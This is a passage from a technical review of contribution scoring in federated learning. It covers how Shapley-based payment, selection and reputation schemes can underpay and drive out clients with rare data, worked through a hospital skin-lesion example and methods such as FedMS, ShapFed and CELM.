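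Larger medical projects offer evidence on data volume but no contribution scores for individual hospitals. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* describes a model for outlining brain tumours. The preliminary shared model was significantly better than the public starting model, but the final version, trained on more data, was not significantly better than the preliminary one. However, *Data Amount Heterogeneity Improves Performance in Federated Learning for Neuroimaging* found that training across one large site and several small ones worked better than training across equal-sized sites with the same total data, which is some reason to value a large client beyond its share of the data.

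The timing of a contribution measurement matters in hospitals too. *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis* reports that, in a federation of three centres, training beyond 50 rounds improved the model at some sites and made it worse at others, possibly because the model overfitted to the dominant patterns. A site that loses accuracy in the late rounds might still have contributed a lot in the early ones, and a score taken only at the end would not reflect that contribution.

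## From score to payment, selection and withdrawal

A contribution score has no effect until the server acts on it. Researchers have proposed using scores to divide money, choose among bids, decide how good a model each client gets back, build client reputations and pick who trains in the next round. Most of these uses disadvantage a minority-data client such as hospital D, and the losses can add up until it leaves the federation.

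### Dividing a budget

The simplest scheme divides a fixed budget in proportion to the scores. When 5% of the test set showed dark skin, it gave D about €4,500 of €100,000 and each of the other three about €31,800. Because the budget is fixed, the other three gain from any rule that lowers D's score.

The scheme of Travadi, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness Dynamics in Federated Learning*, needs no outside budget. Each client earns money by using the model, and the server moves money between clients. Client $i$ has revenue $u_i$, which depends on how much the latest round improved the model on the client's own held-out data, and costs $c_i$. The server adds up everyone's profits and shares the total in proportion to each client's contribution $q_i$:

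$$\text{payoff}_i = \frac{q_i}{\sum_j q_j} \sum_j (u_j - c_j)$$

A client whose own profit is above its payoff hands over the difference, and a client whose profit is below it receives money.

D would do well under this rule. In their experiments, Travadi and colleagues measure contribution by leave-one-out on the clients' average accuracy, with each client testing the model on its own data. If the average covers all four hospitals, it falls by 0.2 without D and by 0.075 without A, so D receives 47% of the joint profit. D's photographs are the same as before, but its patients now have a quarter of the weight in the average instead of a twentieth.

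### Auctions and contracts

In an auction, clients offer to take part at a price and the server picks the best offers. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Németh, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) describes the FMore auction, in which clients report how much data they hold and how long they take to train. FMore sped up training on handwritten digits by 40–60%, measured in rounds. Hospital D holds a third as many photographs as any other hospital, so it would have to ask for much less money to win.

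Other auctions rank clients by measured quality. *A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Soltani, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a system by Deng and colleagues that picks the set of clients with the highest total quality its budget can cover. Suppose each hospital asks for €30,000, the server has €100,000, enough for three of them, and it measures quality by the Shapley value. If dark skin makes up 20% of the test set, D has the lowest score, so the server picks A, B and C, even though leaving out D lowers accuracy twice as much as leaving out A. The server makes this mistake because adding up Shapley values counts what A, B and C have in common more than once.

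With contracts, the server publishes a list of offers, and each client accepts the one that suits it, or none. Nagalapatti and Narayanam (2021), in *Game of Gradients*, object that one such scheme assumes the server already knows the quality of each client's data. A server that knew how much D's photographs could help dark-skinned patients could offer D a good contract, but if it relied on the score, its offer would be poor.

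Pang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents*, pay clients for making their data more typical. The server announces a payment rule and a reference mix of data, and each client then decides how much effort to put into collecting more examples. The distance between client $k$'s data and the reference is

$$\delta_k = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i \big| p^{(k)}_i - p^{(c)}_i \big|$$

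where $p^{(k)}_i$ is the share of type $i$ in the client's data and $p^{(c)}_i$ its share in the reference. Pang and colleagues use this distance because their bound on how fast the model learns gets worse as it grows.

If the reference is the federation's own mix, with 10% dark skin, A's distance is 0.1 and D's is 0.9. A can bring its distance to zero by adding 33 photographs of dark skin, while D would need to add 900 photographs of light skin, which the federation already has plenty of. The choice of reference matters here as much as the choice of test set does for other measures. If the reference were half light and half dark skin, A and D would both start at 0.5.

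### A worse model as the reward

Money has drawbacks as a reward. Wu, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive-Aware Federated Learning with Training-Time Model Rewards*, point out that clients can leave before payday and that a federation may have no clear source of revenue. They propose paying in model quality during training. Each client keeps its own version of the model, and a client that contributes more gets to average in more of the other clients' updates. With $N$ clients, client $i$ receives its own update plus $\lceil \gamma_i (N-1) \rceil$ others chosen at random, where

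$$\gamma_i = \min\left\{ \left( \frac{p_i}{p_{\text{ceil}}} \right)^{1-\kappa},\; 1 \right\}$$

Here $p_i$ is the client's contribution, $p_{\text{ceil}}$ is the contribution that earns the full reward, and $\kappa$ runs from 0 to 1 and sets how generously the server shares.

Suppose the server uses the Shapley values at 5% dark skin and sets the ceiling at A's score. With $\kappa = 0$, D's rate is 0.14, so it gets one other hospital's update each round while A gets all three. With $\kappa = 0.5$, D gets two. This scheme is better for D than the cosine gradient reward, which could withhold everything the model had learnt from D's own photographs. But D has only 100 photographs, so it probably depends more than the other hospitals do on what the model learns from their 900 about the shape and texture of lesions.

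Wu and colleagues also give every client, with a fixed probability each round, a shared reference model. They prove that all the clients' models then approach the best shared model, the one with the lowest average loss, provided contributions do not fade too quickly. They assume that every client wants this model, even, for example, a client that has data only for the digits 0 to 2 and still wants a model that reads all ten.

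They also prove that no client does worse than it would alone, but the proof assumes that a client's reward never falls when others contribute more. Real federations can break that assumption. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the shared model for retinal images performed far worse for one client than the client's own model did. Giving such a client a worse copy of the shared model would penalise it twice, because even the full model performed poorly on its patients' images.

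### Reputation

A reputation carries a client's past scores into later rounds or projects. Soltani and colleagues describe a system by Kang and colleagues that combines a server's own experience of a client with reports from other servers, taking into account how recent and frequent the interactions were. When clients hold similar data, the system compares the model's performance with and without each update and discards the update if the difference falls below a threshold. When their data differ, it treats clients that keep sending similar updates as unreliable, because attackers who control several clients tend to send copies.

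The first test could discard D's update if D's data lower accuracy on light skin enough to make its leave-one-out score negative. The second test would instead suspect A, B and C, because their updates look alike. A bad reputation might also follow D to a different federation, where its photographs might not be rare. Reputation schemes require the server to recognise clients from one round to the next, so they suit hospitals better than phones, which may join only once.

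### The chance of being picked

A server that cannot train with every client in every round may prefer the ones that scored well. In S-FedAvg, the method of Nagalapatti and Narayanam, the server keeps a relevance $\varphi_k$ for each client and updates it after every round in which the client takes part:

$$\varphi_k \leftarrow 0.75\, \varphi_k + 0.25\, \phi_k$$

where $\phi_k$ is the client's Shapley value for the round. The server draws clients for the next round with probabilities proportional to $e^{\varphi_k}$.

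If A, B and C scored 0.285 in every round and D scored 0.04, their relevances would settle at those values. A, B and C would each have a 26% chance of being drawn first and D would have 21%, a small penalty. But if the server recorded accuracy in percentage points, the scores would be 28.5 and 4, and D's chance would be less than one in a hundred billion. Changing the units can effectively exclude a client because the ratio between two clients' chances grows exponentially with the difference between their scores.

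Nagalapatti and Narayanam tested S-FedAvg with ten clients, and the server picked five each round. The model had to recognise even digits, but four clients held odd digits falsely labelled as even ones. S-FedAvg gave these four lower relevance throughout, and training became much steadier. But Nagalapatti and Narayanam call a client irrelevant if its updates make the shared model worse on the server's test set, so D is irrelevant whenever its data lower accuracy on light skin more than they raise it on dark skin.

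*Greedy Shapley Client Selection for Communication-Efficient Federated Learning* (Singhal, Pandey and Popovski, 2023) introduces GreedyFed, which first picks every client once, in random order, and scores it with GTG-Shapley. After that, it always picks the clients with the highest average scores. Singhal and colleagues argue that other clients still get a turn, because the gains shrink as the model improves, which gradually lowers the averages of the clients picked most often.

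The argument works for clients with positive scores. But an average of shrinking gains stays above zero, so a client whose score starts below zero might never be selected again. GreedyFed would have stopped picking D after the worked round in which D improved the model but still scored about −0.03.

The table gives the test accuracy of GreedyFed, FedAvg with random selection, and Power-of-Choice, which picks the clients whose data gives the model the highest loss. Each figure is a percentage averaged over five runs.

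| Dataset | Clients' data | GreedyFed | Random | Power-of-Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | almost one class each | 94.1 | 92.2 | 91.6 |
| MNIST | similar mixes | 94.0 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | almost one class each | 85.2 | 82.8 | 69.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | similar mixes | 84.8 | 85.4 | 85.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | almost one class each | 50.3 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | similar mixes | 50.8 | 51.7 | 51.8 |

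Greedy selection helps most when clients differ most, which is also when one would expect it to neglect some of them. But all three datasets have roughly equal numbers of images per class, and there were 200 or 300 clients, so many clients held each class and none was in D's position. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the Shapley value may be unfair to Mavericks and that their test and training data had similar mixes.

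Selection can also affect payment, because the federated Shapley value gives a client a score of zero for every round in which it does not take part. For this reason, Singhal and colleagues average a client's score over only the rounds in which it took part.

Some servers use updates as they arrive instead of selecting clients, which favours fast clients. If D takes 20 minutes to produce an update and the other three hospitals take 10, D sends one update in seven instead of one in four. *FedRAW* (2026) proves in general that clients with rare labels lose influence this way if they are slower on average.

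### How a low score could drive D out

Suppose taking part costs D €10,000 in staff time, legal work and computing. Its payment of €4,500 leaves it €5,500 short, so D leaves unless having the model is worth that much to it. If D leaves, the server trains without it and splits the same €100,000 three ways, so A, B and C get €33,300 each. Accuracy on dark skin falls from 0.8 to 0, but accuracy on the whole test set falls only from 0.895 to 0.855, because 95% of its photographs show light skin.

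Even by its own measure, the server spends its money poorly. It pays A €31,800, and losing A would lower accuracy by 9.5 points, so it pays about €3,350 a point. Covering D's costs would have preserved 4 points for €10,000, or €2,500 a point. Payments based on Shapley value don't reflect this difference because they credit A for accuracy that B and C could have supplied.

The damage can then spread to the data the server collects later. Dermatologists who see the model fail on dark skin will stop using it for those patients. If the server draws its next test set from the model's users, the share of dark skin might fall from 5% to 2%. Another hospital with photographs like D's would then score 0.016, and the server would offer it about €1,800. Each time this cycle repeats, similar hospitals become less likely to join.

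### Do clients leave over low rewards?

Low scores lead directly to low pay only where pay is based on scores, and the organisations that Kuo and colleagues interviewed did not pay this way. The evidence that scores affect selection comes from simulations, including those in which a single Maverick scored below average early in training.

The evidence that clients leave over low rewards is weaker. Geimer and colleagues suggest that unstable scores could make participants less willing to take part, and Wu and colleagues say the same of insufficient rewards, but neither group observed clients leaving. Németh and colleagues found in 2022 that work on incentives generally left the decision to stop with the server, and proposed future work on clients' own decisions.

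Travadi and colleagues report that their scheme makes federations last longer, which sounds like evidence on this point. However, no client in their experiments decides anything. After each round the server looks at the clients that made a loss and removes the set that maximises

$$\sum_{\text{kept}} (u_i - c_i) \;-\; \mu\, \frac{\sum_{\text{removed}} q_i}{\sum_{\text{kept}} q_i}$$

The first term favours removing loss-makers. The second protects clients that contribute a lot, and the constant $\mu$ sets how strongly. With five clients that each held a different collection of digits, clients stayed longer when $\mu$ was larger. The formula nearly guarantees this because a larger $\mu$ increases the penalty for every removal.

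The money transfers do not appear in the formula, so fairer payment cannot have kept the clients in. In an example from Travadi and colleagues, one client loses 0.05 in a round and supplies half of the round's contribution. If everyone stayed, the transfers would turn its loss into a profit of 0.025, but the server still removes it when $\mu$ is below about 0.036.

The same rule can penalize clients that collect more data. In another experiment, a client that collected five times as much data as the others had five times their costs and about the same benefit, and the server removed it first. The server also removed a client with 30% wrong labels early, as intended.

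*Maximizing Global Model Appeal in Federated Learning* (Cho, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues, 2022) simulates clients that can opt out of training. Each client briefly trains a model on its own data and, after the first few rounds, takes part only while the shared model has a lower loss than its own. Under standard methods, and under methods designed for fairness, many clients opted out, which left little data to learn from and made the shared model worse. The paper's own method, MaxFL, kept more clients and improved test accuracy by 22–40% for clients that had trained and by 18–50% for new ones.

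This is good evidence that departures hurt a model when clients leave because it serves them badly. It does not show that real organisations leave for this reason, and it does not involve pay. MaxFL also retains clients overall by giving very little weight to those it serves worst. It weights an update by $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function of the gap between the client's loss and its threshold. The weight peaks when the gap is zero, then falls to 42% of the peak at a gap of 2 and 7% at a gap of 4. A client like D, whose loss is far above its threshold, would have almost no influence on the model.

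### What a departure costs

Researchers can measure how a client's departure affects the model by training without that client, as *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* did for hospitals. Overall accuracy can hide the harm to the missing client's own patients. *Keep It Simple* (2023) found that federated learning is robust to clients dropping out at random, but the effect depended on the site. Losing either of two particular clients lowered accuracy by less than 5%.

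*Mitigating Persistent Client Dropout in Asynchronous Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) considers what the remaining clients can do when one drops out permanently. They can keep using its last model, which never improves and can hinder the others' training, or delete it and lose what they could still have learned from that client's data. This loss matters most when no other client has similar data.

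### When the people leave

The last part of the loop, in which poor accuracy drives away the people it affects, has its best evidence outside federated learning. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied services that retrain on their users' data, such as speech recognisers. If group $k$ has $\lambda_k$ users, then in the next period it has

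$$\lambda_k' = \lambda_k\, \nu(R_k) + b_k$$

where $R_k$ is the group's average loss, $\nu$ is the fraction of users who stay at that loss, and $b_k$ is the number of new arrivals.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups join a service every month, and the fraction of each group's users who leave each month equals the model's error rate for that group. A group with 90% accuracy settles at 1,000 users, while one with 60% accuracy settles at 250. The service then has four times as much data from the first group, even though equal numbers join from both. If it retrains to minimise average loss, accuracy for the smaller group falls again.

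Hashimoto and colleagues prove that this can happen even when both groups start with equal numbers and equal accuracy. If improving the model for one group hurts the other enough, any small imbalance grows. In a simulation with 1,000 arrivals per group per round, one group usually began to lose accuracy rapidly after about 300 rounds.

They also ran an experiment with crowd workers, using text-completion systems trained on 366,361 tweets that mixed African-American English and Standard American English in different proportions. Workers copied out ten tweets in one of the dialects with the help of one system, then said whether they would keep using it, giving 1,000 responses in total. For African-American English, 70% would keep using the ordinary system and 85% would keep using one trained to do well in the worst case.

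The answers support the idea that people would rather leave a system that serves them badly. However, the workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they were copying, and people who say they would leave may not do so. The long-run decline was calculated by putting the answers into the formula. Patients also differ from keyboard users because few of them know which model read their photograph, so a doctor or hospital would have to decide for them whether to leave.

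Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, prove a broader result. Suppose a service has two groups of users, and whenever one group's share grows, the system treats that group better and the other worse, so that more of the first group stays. If the service starts out nearly empty, for example, any shift in the groups' shares then continues in the same direction, and one group can almost disappear. Common fairness rules, such as equal false positive rates, help only if they equalise whatever makes people leave. This suggests that equal accuracy would not be enough to keep D if it is leaving over money, and that money would not be enough if it is leaving because the model works poorly for its patients.

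### Breaking the loop

Picking clients with high loss reverses the usual effect of a low score. If the model gets 80% of light-skin cases right and 50% of dark-skin cases, D has the highest loss and the server picks it first. Németh and colleagues report that Power-of-Choice, which selects clients this way, reached 60% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST in half as many rounds as random selection. In the table above, however, it ended 13 points behind random selection on the same dataset when each client had almost one class. A client with wrong labels also has a high loss, so the server may pick the clients with the worst data.

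The server can also give such clients more weight instead of picking them more often. Németh and colleagues describe one such method, q-FFL, which raised the accuracy of the worst-served client by 3% on Fashion-MNIST without lowering the average. The worst-case training of Hashimoto and colleagues applies a similar idea to single examples. It ignores every example whose loss is below a threshold and gives extra weight to the rest, so it doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. In their simulation, it kept accuracy at about 80%, while accuracy under ordinary training collapsed.

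Neither remedy changes what D is paid. High-loss selection could even leave D worse off, because every extra round uses more of D's computing time. If its share of the budget stays at 4.5%, D loses more money the more often the server selects it.

A server that selects by score can also explore, which means sometimes picking clients for reasons other than their score. *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning* warns that selecting by score alone can sideline clients with rare and useful data. In its method, FedOwen, the server picks clients at random with probability $\epsilon$. Otherwise it ranks them by

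$$s_i = g_i + c \sqrt{\frac{\ln(t+1)}{\sigma_i + 1}}$$

where $t$ is the round, $\sigma_i$ counts how often the server has picked client $i$, $c$ is a constant, and $g_i$ is the client's score, or zero if the score is below a small floor.

The floor would help D by raising its score from −0.03 to zero, although the paper presents it as a penalty. The second term would help more. With $c = 0.1$, after 100 rounds a client that the server has picked once gets a bonus of 0.15, and one it has picked 50 times gets 0.03. If D had been picked once, it would rank above a client picked 50 times that scores 0.05. Random picks alone would help little. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and the server picks ten of 100 clients, a client that never wins on score trains in one round out of 100, compared with one in ten under random selection. The paper's figures for overall accuracy do not show whether exploration helped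 the rare classes.

The most direct remedy is for the server to deliberately favor clients with data from the rare group. Németh and colleagues suggest inclusion policies that guarantee a place to clients with small amounts of data from under-represented groups. Nagalapatti and Narayanam propose scoring clients separately on each class so that a server can reward those with data from a rare class. *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) scores clients by class without a test set.

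In the hospital example, a modest change to the test set's weights would be enough to cover D's costs. If the server gave dark skin a weight of one ninth instead of one twentieth, D's share of the total score would be 10%. D would receive €10,000, and A, B and C would receive €30,000 each.

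## Scores that give rare classes more weight

A server can keep the Shapley value and still pay more for rare data by changing only the utility function, so that rare cases count for more than their share of the test set. In the hospital example, a weight of one ninth for dark skin would cover D's costs, but someone has to choose that figure. *Rewarding the Rare* (Yang, Buyukates and Markopoulou, 2025) presents FedMS, a method that sets the weights automatically, giving a class more weight the worse the model does on it. FedMS is meant for Mavericks, which are clients that hold a class no other client has.

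### Weights that rise as accuracy falls

After each round, the server rebuilds models from the clients' updates and measures their accuracy on each class separately. This gives client $i$ one Shapley value per class, $\phi_i^c$. The server also finds the coalition whose rebuilt model has the highest sum of class accuracies. If $\hat v_c$ is that model's accuracy on class $c$, the weight of the class is

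$$\beta_c = \frac{e^{(1-\hat v_c)/T}}{\sum_{c'} e^{(1-\hat v_{c'})/T}}$$

The constant $T$, called the temperature, sets how steeply the weights rise as accuracy falls. A high temperature makes them almost equal, and a very low one puts nearly all the weight on the least accurate class. With a common class at an accuracy of 0.8, a rare class at 0.1 and a temperature of 0.5, the numerators are $e^{0.4} = 1.49$ and $e^{1.8} = 6.05$, so the rare class gets 0.80 of the weight.

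The client's reward for the round is $\sum_c \beta_c\, \phi_i^c$. By additivity, this is the ordinary Shapley value of a weighted accuracy, so all four axioms still hold within a round.

The weights matter most when a Maverick's data reduce performance on the other classes. Suppose nine of ten classes are at 0.8 and the Maverick's class is at 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, the weights are 0.31 for the Maverick's class and 0.077 for each of the others. If the Maverick's Shapley value is 0.5 on its class and −0.08 on each of the others, it scores −0.02 when all classes count equally and 0.10 under FedMS.

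The weight increases with difficulty, and a class can be difficult without being rare. If two diagnoses look alike in photographs, the model will do badly on both even if every hospital has thousands of examples. The high weight on such classes adds little to any client's score, because no client improves the model on them, but it leaves less weight for classes on which clients did make progress.

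FedMS also uses the scores to select clients. The server keeps a running average of each client's class scores, with 60% of the weight on the old value. It multiplies these averages by the current class weights and draws the next round's clients with probabilities proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. When the model does badly on a class, clients that previously improved its performance on that class become more likely to train again. The server then averages only the updates of the best coalition and discards the rest.

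### What the FedMS experiments found

An earlier version of the work, *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning*, tested the rewards in two settings, on MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. In the first, all five clients, one of them a Maverick, trained in every round. In the second, the server picked five clients per round from 50, two of which were Mavericks with one class each.

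Under ordinary Shapley rewards, the Mavericks earned less than the other clients in both settings, although accuracy rose when the Maverick took part. The average gap was considerable in the five-client setting. Interference with the other classes probably lowered the Maverick's score there, as in the Maverick study. The result for two Mavericks is harder to reconcile with the 2021 version of that study, in which two or three Mavericks scored close to the average.

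Under FedMS, the Mavericks earned more than the other clients. The preprint calls this distribution fairer, but a rule that gives more weight to the Mavericks' classes will almost always raise their rewards. The comparison therefore shows that the rule works as designed, but not that the new amounts are right.

The accuracy results are more informative. The table gives the final test accuracy (%) with 50 clients, using class scores estimated by GTG-Shapley.

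| Dataset | FedMS | Random (FedAvg) | S-FedAvg | GreedyFed | Power-of-Choice | FedEMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 82.9 | 73.8 | 74.0 | 73.9 | 74.5 | 73.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.8 | 60.9 | 61.5 | 59.9 | 61.7 | 62.7 |

The two rare digits make up about a fifth of the MNIST test set, so a model that never recognises them can reach at most 80%. A model that got 92% of the common digits right and none of the rare ones would score about 74%, as the rival methods did. FedAvg, S-FedAvg and FedEMD reached similar accuracy with and without the Mavericks, which is consistent with their missing the rare digits. If FedMS did equally well on the common digits, its nine extra points mean that it recognised about 46% of the rare ones. This is only an estimate, because the preprint gives no accuracy for individual classes.

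On CIFAR-10, the lead over FedEMD, which picks clients by their class mix, is about two points. Chance could explain part of that, because the preprint's three accuracy figures for FedAvg, one for each Shapley estimation method, differ by up to a point even though FedAvg uses no Shapley values.

The preprint did not test the two parts of FedMS separately, so it is also unclear which one produced the gain. In the ten-class example, a Maverick whose Shapley value on its own class was 0.8 would add 0.25 to its score, making it only 28% more likely to be drawn than an otherwise equal client. That seems too small to take a model from recognising almost none of the rare digits to nearly half. Averaging only the best coalition's updates may matter more, because it lets the server discard updates that would make the model forget a rare class.

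### Class scores without a test set

FedMS needs test examples of every class. Two other methods try to get the same information from the clients' updates. One is ShapFed, from *Redefining Contributions* (Tastan, Fares and colleagues, 2024). It rescales each of its class-by-class cosines to run from 0 to 1 and averages them to get the client's score $\gamma_i$.

The server uses the score twice. It weights the client's update by $\gamma_i$ when averaging, and it sends back a blend of the shared model and the client's own:

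$$\bar w_i = \gamma_i\, w_s + (1-\gamma_i)\, w_i$$

A client with a low score gets a model closer to the one it already had, so ShapFed pays in model quality.

The scores change the averaging weights very little. Suppose that one of four clients is the only one with data from one of ten classes. Its cosine for that class is 1 and the other clients' is 0.2, while all four clients have a cosine of 0.8 for each of the remaining nine classes. The sole holder then scores 0.91 and the others score 0.87 each. This gives the sole holder a weight of 25.9% in the average, compared with 25% if the server ignored the scores.

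In a CIFAR-10 experiment by Tastan and colleagues, one of four clients was in this position. Training alone, it reached 75.2% balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally. It did slightly worse with FedAvg, at 74.6%, and better with ShapFed, at 79.8%, the highest of the four clients.

This client also had the most data and did best on its own. The reward rule was worse for small clients in a federation of six skin-image centres. Weighted averaging alone gave every centre a better model than FedAvg did. When Tastan and colleagues added the blended models, the largest centre lost 0.8 percentage points, while the two smallest, with 655 and 351 training images, lost 14.2 and 8.0 points.

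CELM, the method in *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning*, gives a sole holder much more weight. For each client and class, the server starts from an image of random noise and changes its pixels step by step to raise the client model's raw output for that class as far as it can. A model that has seen many examples of a class should reach a high output, and one that has seen none should not. The server subtracts the shared model's average output, sets negative results to zero and calls what remains the client's evidence $q_{i,c}$. With $K$ classes, the score is the client's average share of the evidence:

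$$c_i = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{c=1}^{K} \frac{q_{i,c}}{\sum_j q_{j,c}}$$

If one of four clients has all the evidence for one class and a quarter of the evidence for each of nine other classes, it scores (1 + 9 × 0.25)/10 = 0.325. The other three clients score 0.225 each.

The CELM experiments are among the few that report accuracy on the rare classes. They used three random seeds and five clients, at least one of which was a Maverick.

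| Accuracy on rare classes (%) | FedAvg, equal weights | Cosine gradient Shapley value | ShapFed | CELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.8 | 0.0 | 82.0 | 90.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40.0 | 0.0 | 38.2 | 61.2 |

The cosine gradient Shapley value removed the rare classes from the model, the clearest confirmation so far that scoring by agreement with the average suppresses rare data. ShapFed did no better than equal weights, as expected from the small differences between its weights. CELM also improved balanced accuracy over all classes, by 2.5 and 3.9 points over FedAvg. On the same kind of skin-image federation, it reached 70.2% balanced accuracy, against 61.3% for FedAvg. On the mildest of three randomly generated uneven splits of CIFAR-10, however, it beat FedAvg by only 0.2 points.

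The server computes the scores only in the first 5% of rounds and then freezes them, because every client's model soon recognises every class. With five clients and ten classes, each of these rounds still requires 12,000 optimisation steps, and this number grows with the number of clients times the number of classes. It is also unclear how to score a hospital that joins after the scores are frozen.

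### Pay or influence

A larger weight in the average helps D's patients, because the model learns more from D's photographs, but it does not add to D's budget. FedMS calculates a reward, though nobody was paid in its experiments. ShapFed changes both the average and the quality of the model each client receives, while CELM changes only the average.

The Trajectory Shapley Value also changes only the average. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* proposes that the server train the shared model briefly on its own held-out data each round and treat the result, $\Delta_{\text{val}}$, as the ideal update. The utility of a coalition falls with the distance between its average update $\Delta_S$ and this ideal:

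$$v(S) = \left(1 + \frac{\lVert \Delta_S - \Delta_{\text{val}} \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{val}} \rVert^2}\right)^{-1}$$

The server adds up each client's Shapley values over the rounds and uses the total as the client's weight, or zero if the total is negative.

Despite the title, this utility gives rare classes no extra weight, and whether it rewards a client with rare data depends on the server's own data mix. In the example with two parameters, A, B and C each send the update (1, 0) and D sends (0, 1). If 5% of the server's photographs show dark skin, the server's own update might be (0.95, 0.05). D's Shapley value is then −0.17, and the server ignores D's update. If half of the photographs show dark skin and the server's update is (0.5, 0.5), D's value is 0.30 and the others' values are exactly zero, so the server uses only D's update. In the first case, the server may start to use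 D's update later in training, when the model has learnt light skin and the server's update leans more towards dark skin, but D first has to make up its negative total.

The experiment used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, of which 20 had deliberately scrambled labels and 30 were honest but had unusual class mixes. All 20 clients with scrambled labels ended with zero weight, as did many of the honest clients with unusual mixes. The paper's explanation is that their updates added little. It reports only the model's overall accuracy, so readers can't tell whether accuracy fell for any class.

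### Paying for the worst-served group

FedMS works with classes, but suppose the server in the hospital example sorts its test photographs by skin colour and treats light and dark skin as the two classes. The full model's accuracies are 0.9 on light skin and 0.8 on dark skin, so at a temperature of 0.5 the weights are 0.45 and 0.55. D scores 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44, and A scores 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.135. The number of dark-skin photographs in the test set no longer affects the weights, but it still affects the precision of the scores.

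A server could go further and judge the model only by the group it serves worst. The utility is then the lower of the two accuracies:

$$v(S) = \min\{a(S),\, b(S)\}$$

Every coalition without D scores zero, because its model cannot recognise lesions on dark skin. D alone also scores zero, because its model cannot recognise them on light skin. D adds 0.6 if one other hospital has joined before it, and 0.8 if two or three have. D's average contribution is (0 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.8)/4 = 0.55, out of a total of 0.80. A, B and C get 0.083 each.

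| Utility | D's score | A's score | D's share | D's payment from €100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, 5% dark skin | 0.04 | 0.285 | 4.5% | €4,500 |
| Both groups count equally | 0.40 | 0.15 | 47% | €47,100 |
| FedMS weights, temperature 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.135 | 52% | €52,100 |
| FedMS weights, temperature 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.081 | 71% | €70,700 |
| Worst group only | 0.55 | 0.083 | 69% | €68,800 |

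Counting the groups equally accounts for most of the change. Weighting by difficulty adds about five points at the higher temperature and 24 at the lower one, and the example gives no basis for choosing a temperature. *The Surprising Amount of Arbitrariness in Shapley-Value Data Valuation* raises this problem for Shapley methods in general. Their scores depend on many choices by the practitioner, and the learning task does not determine many of them.

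Under the worst-group utility, A, B and C supply 900 photographs and share 31% of the money. Each receives about €10,400, which would barely cover costs of €10,000. Any one of them can leave without lowering the utility, because the other two still bring accuracy on light skin to 0.8. Their leave-one-out scores are so zero, while D's is 0.8.

Such a utility also gives a sole holder of rare data a reason to keep others out. Suppose hospital E applies to join with photographs like D's, and either hospital's data alone would bring accuracy on dark skin to 0.8. If E joined, D's score would fall from 0.55 to 0.21, and its payment from about €68,800 to €26,300. If the utility were average accuracy with 5% dark skin, D would lose only about €2,200. Yet a federation should want a second source of rare data, since the model would no longer depend on a single hospital.

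Paying D this much may still be justified, because the federation can replace A with B but has no replacement for D. A high price might also persuade hospitals like E to start collecting data, but that depends on who decides on new members. If the existing clients can veto them, D has about €42,500 at stake in keeping them out.

### Weights that move during training

FedMS recalculates its weights every round. This helps with client selection, because the server selects a Maverick again when the model starts to forget that client's class. But payments based on these weights vary over time, so clients earn different amounts for the same improvement depending on when they make it.

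The weight also depends on accuracy after the round, so a client that improves a class reduces the weight given to its own improvement. Suppose that the common class stays at 0.8 and D can raise the rare class from 0.1 to 0.8. At a temperature of 0.5, if D does this in one round, both classes end with a weight of 0.5 and D earns 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. If D takes two rounds and reaches 0.45 in the first, it earns 0.23 and then 0.175, about 17% more in total for the same final model.

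Lower temperatures make this worse. At 0.1, raising the rare class to 0.5 in a single round scores 0.38, while raising it to 0.8 scores 0.35, so D would earn more for a worse result. No experiment has tested whether clients would exploit this, and a hospital may not be able to control its progress precisely enough to do so. A server could avoid the problem by fixing the weights before training starts, but the weights would then no longer adapt.

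The FedMS preprint leaves to future work the risk that Mavericks exploit the system or that other clients pose as Mavericks. The journal version includes experiments with adversaries and free-riders.

### Groups the server cannot see

All three class-based methods depend on labels. A classifier has a separate output for every class, so CELM can estimate which classes a client holds from its model alone. On the skin-image federation, CELM's estimated class mix was about half as far from the true mix as a guess that all classes were equally common. The estimate is useful for scoring, but it also lets the server learn roughly which diagnoses each hospital sees.

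The model has an output for each diagnosis but none for skin colour. If D's patients have the same diagnoses as everyone else's, in the same proportions, each diagnosis in the test set is 95% light skin and 5% dark skin. D's Shapley value is then 0.04 for every diagnosis, and since the weights add up to 1, its FedMS score is 0.04 at any temperature. Weighting by class therefore leaves D's share at 4.5%.

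Most arguments for these methods are about people, such as patients with rare diseases or speakers with unfamiliar accents. Class weights can help with rare diseases because each disease is a class, but examples from people with a particular accent or skin colour can belong to many classes. To weight by group, the server needs a record of the group for every test example. For federated learning in healthcare, Pandl, Leiser and colleagues consider it unclear how much bias against subgroups occurs and how best to reward institutions that contribute to trustworthy models.

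The server also needs test examples from the group. If the test set has none, the group's accuracy is undefined and FedMS cannot assign it a weight. If the test set has ten, and the model's true accuracy on the group is 0.8, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 0.13, and the same error affects both the score and the weight. In the hospital example, the obvious source of more photographs of dark skin is D, but D would then be supplying the test data used to set its own pay.

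## Telling rare data apart from bad data

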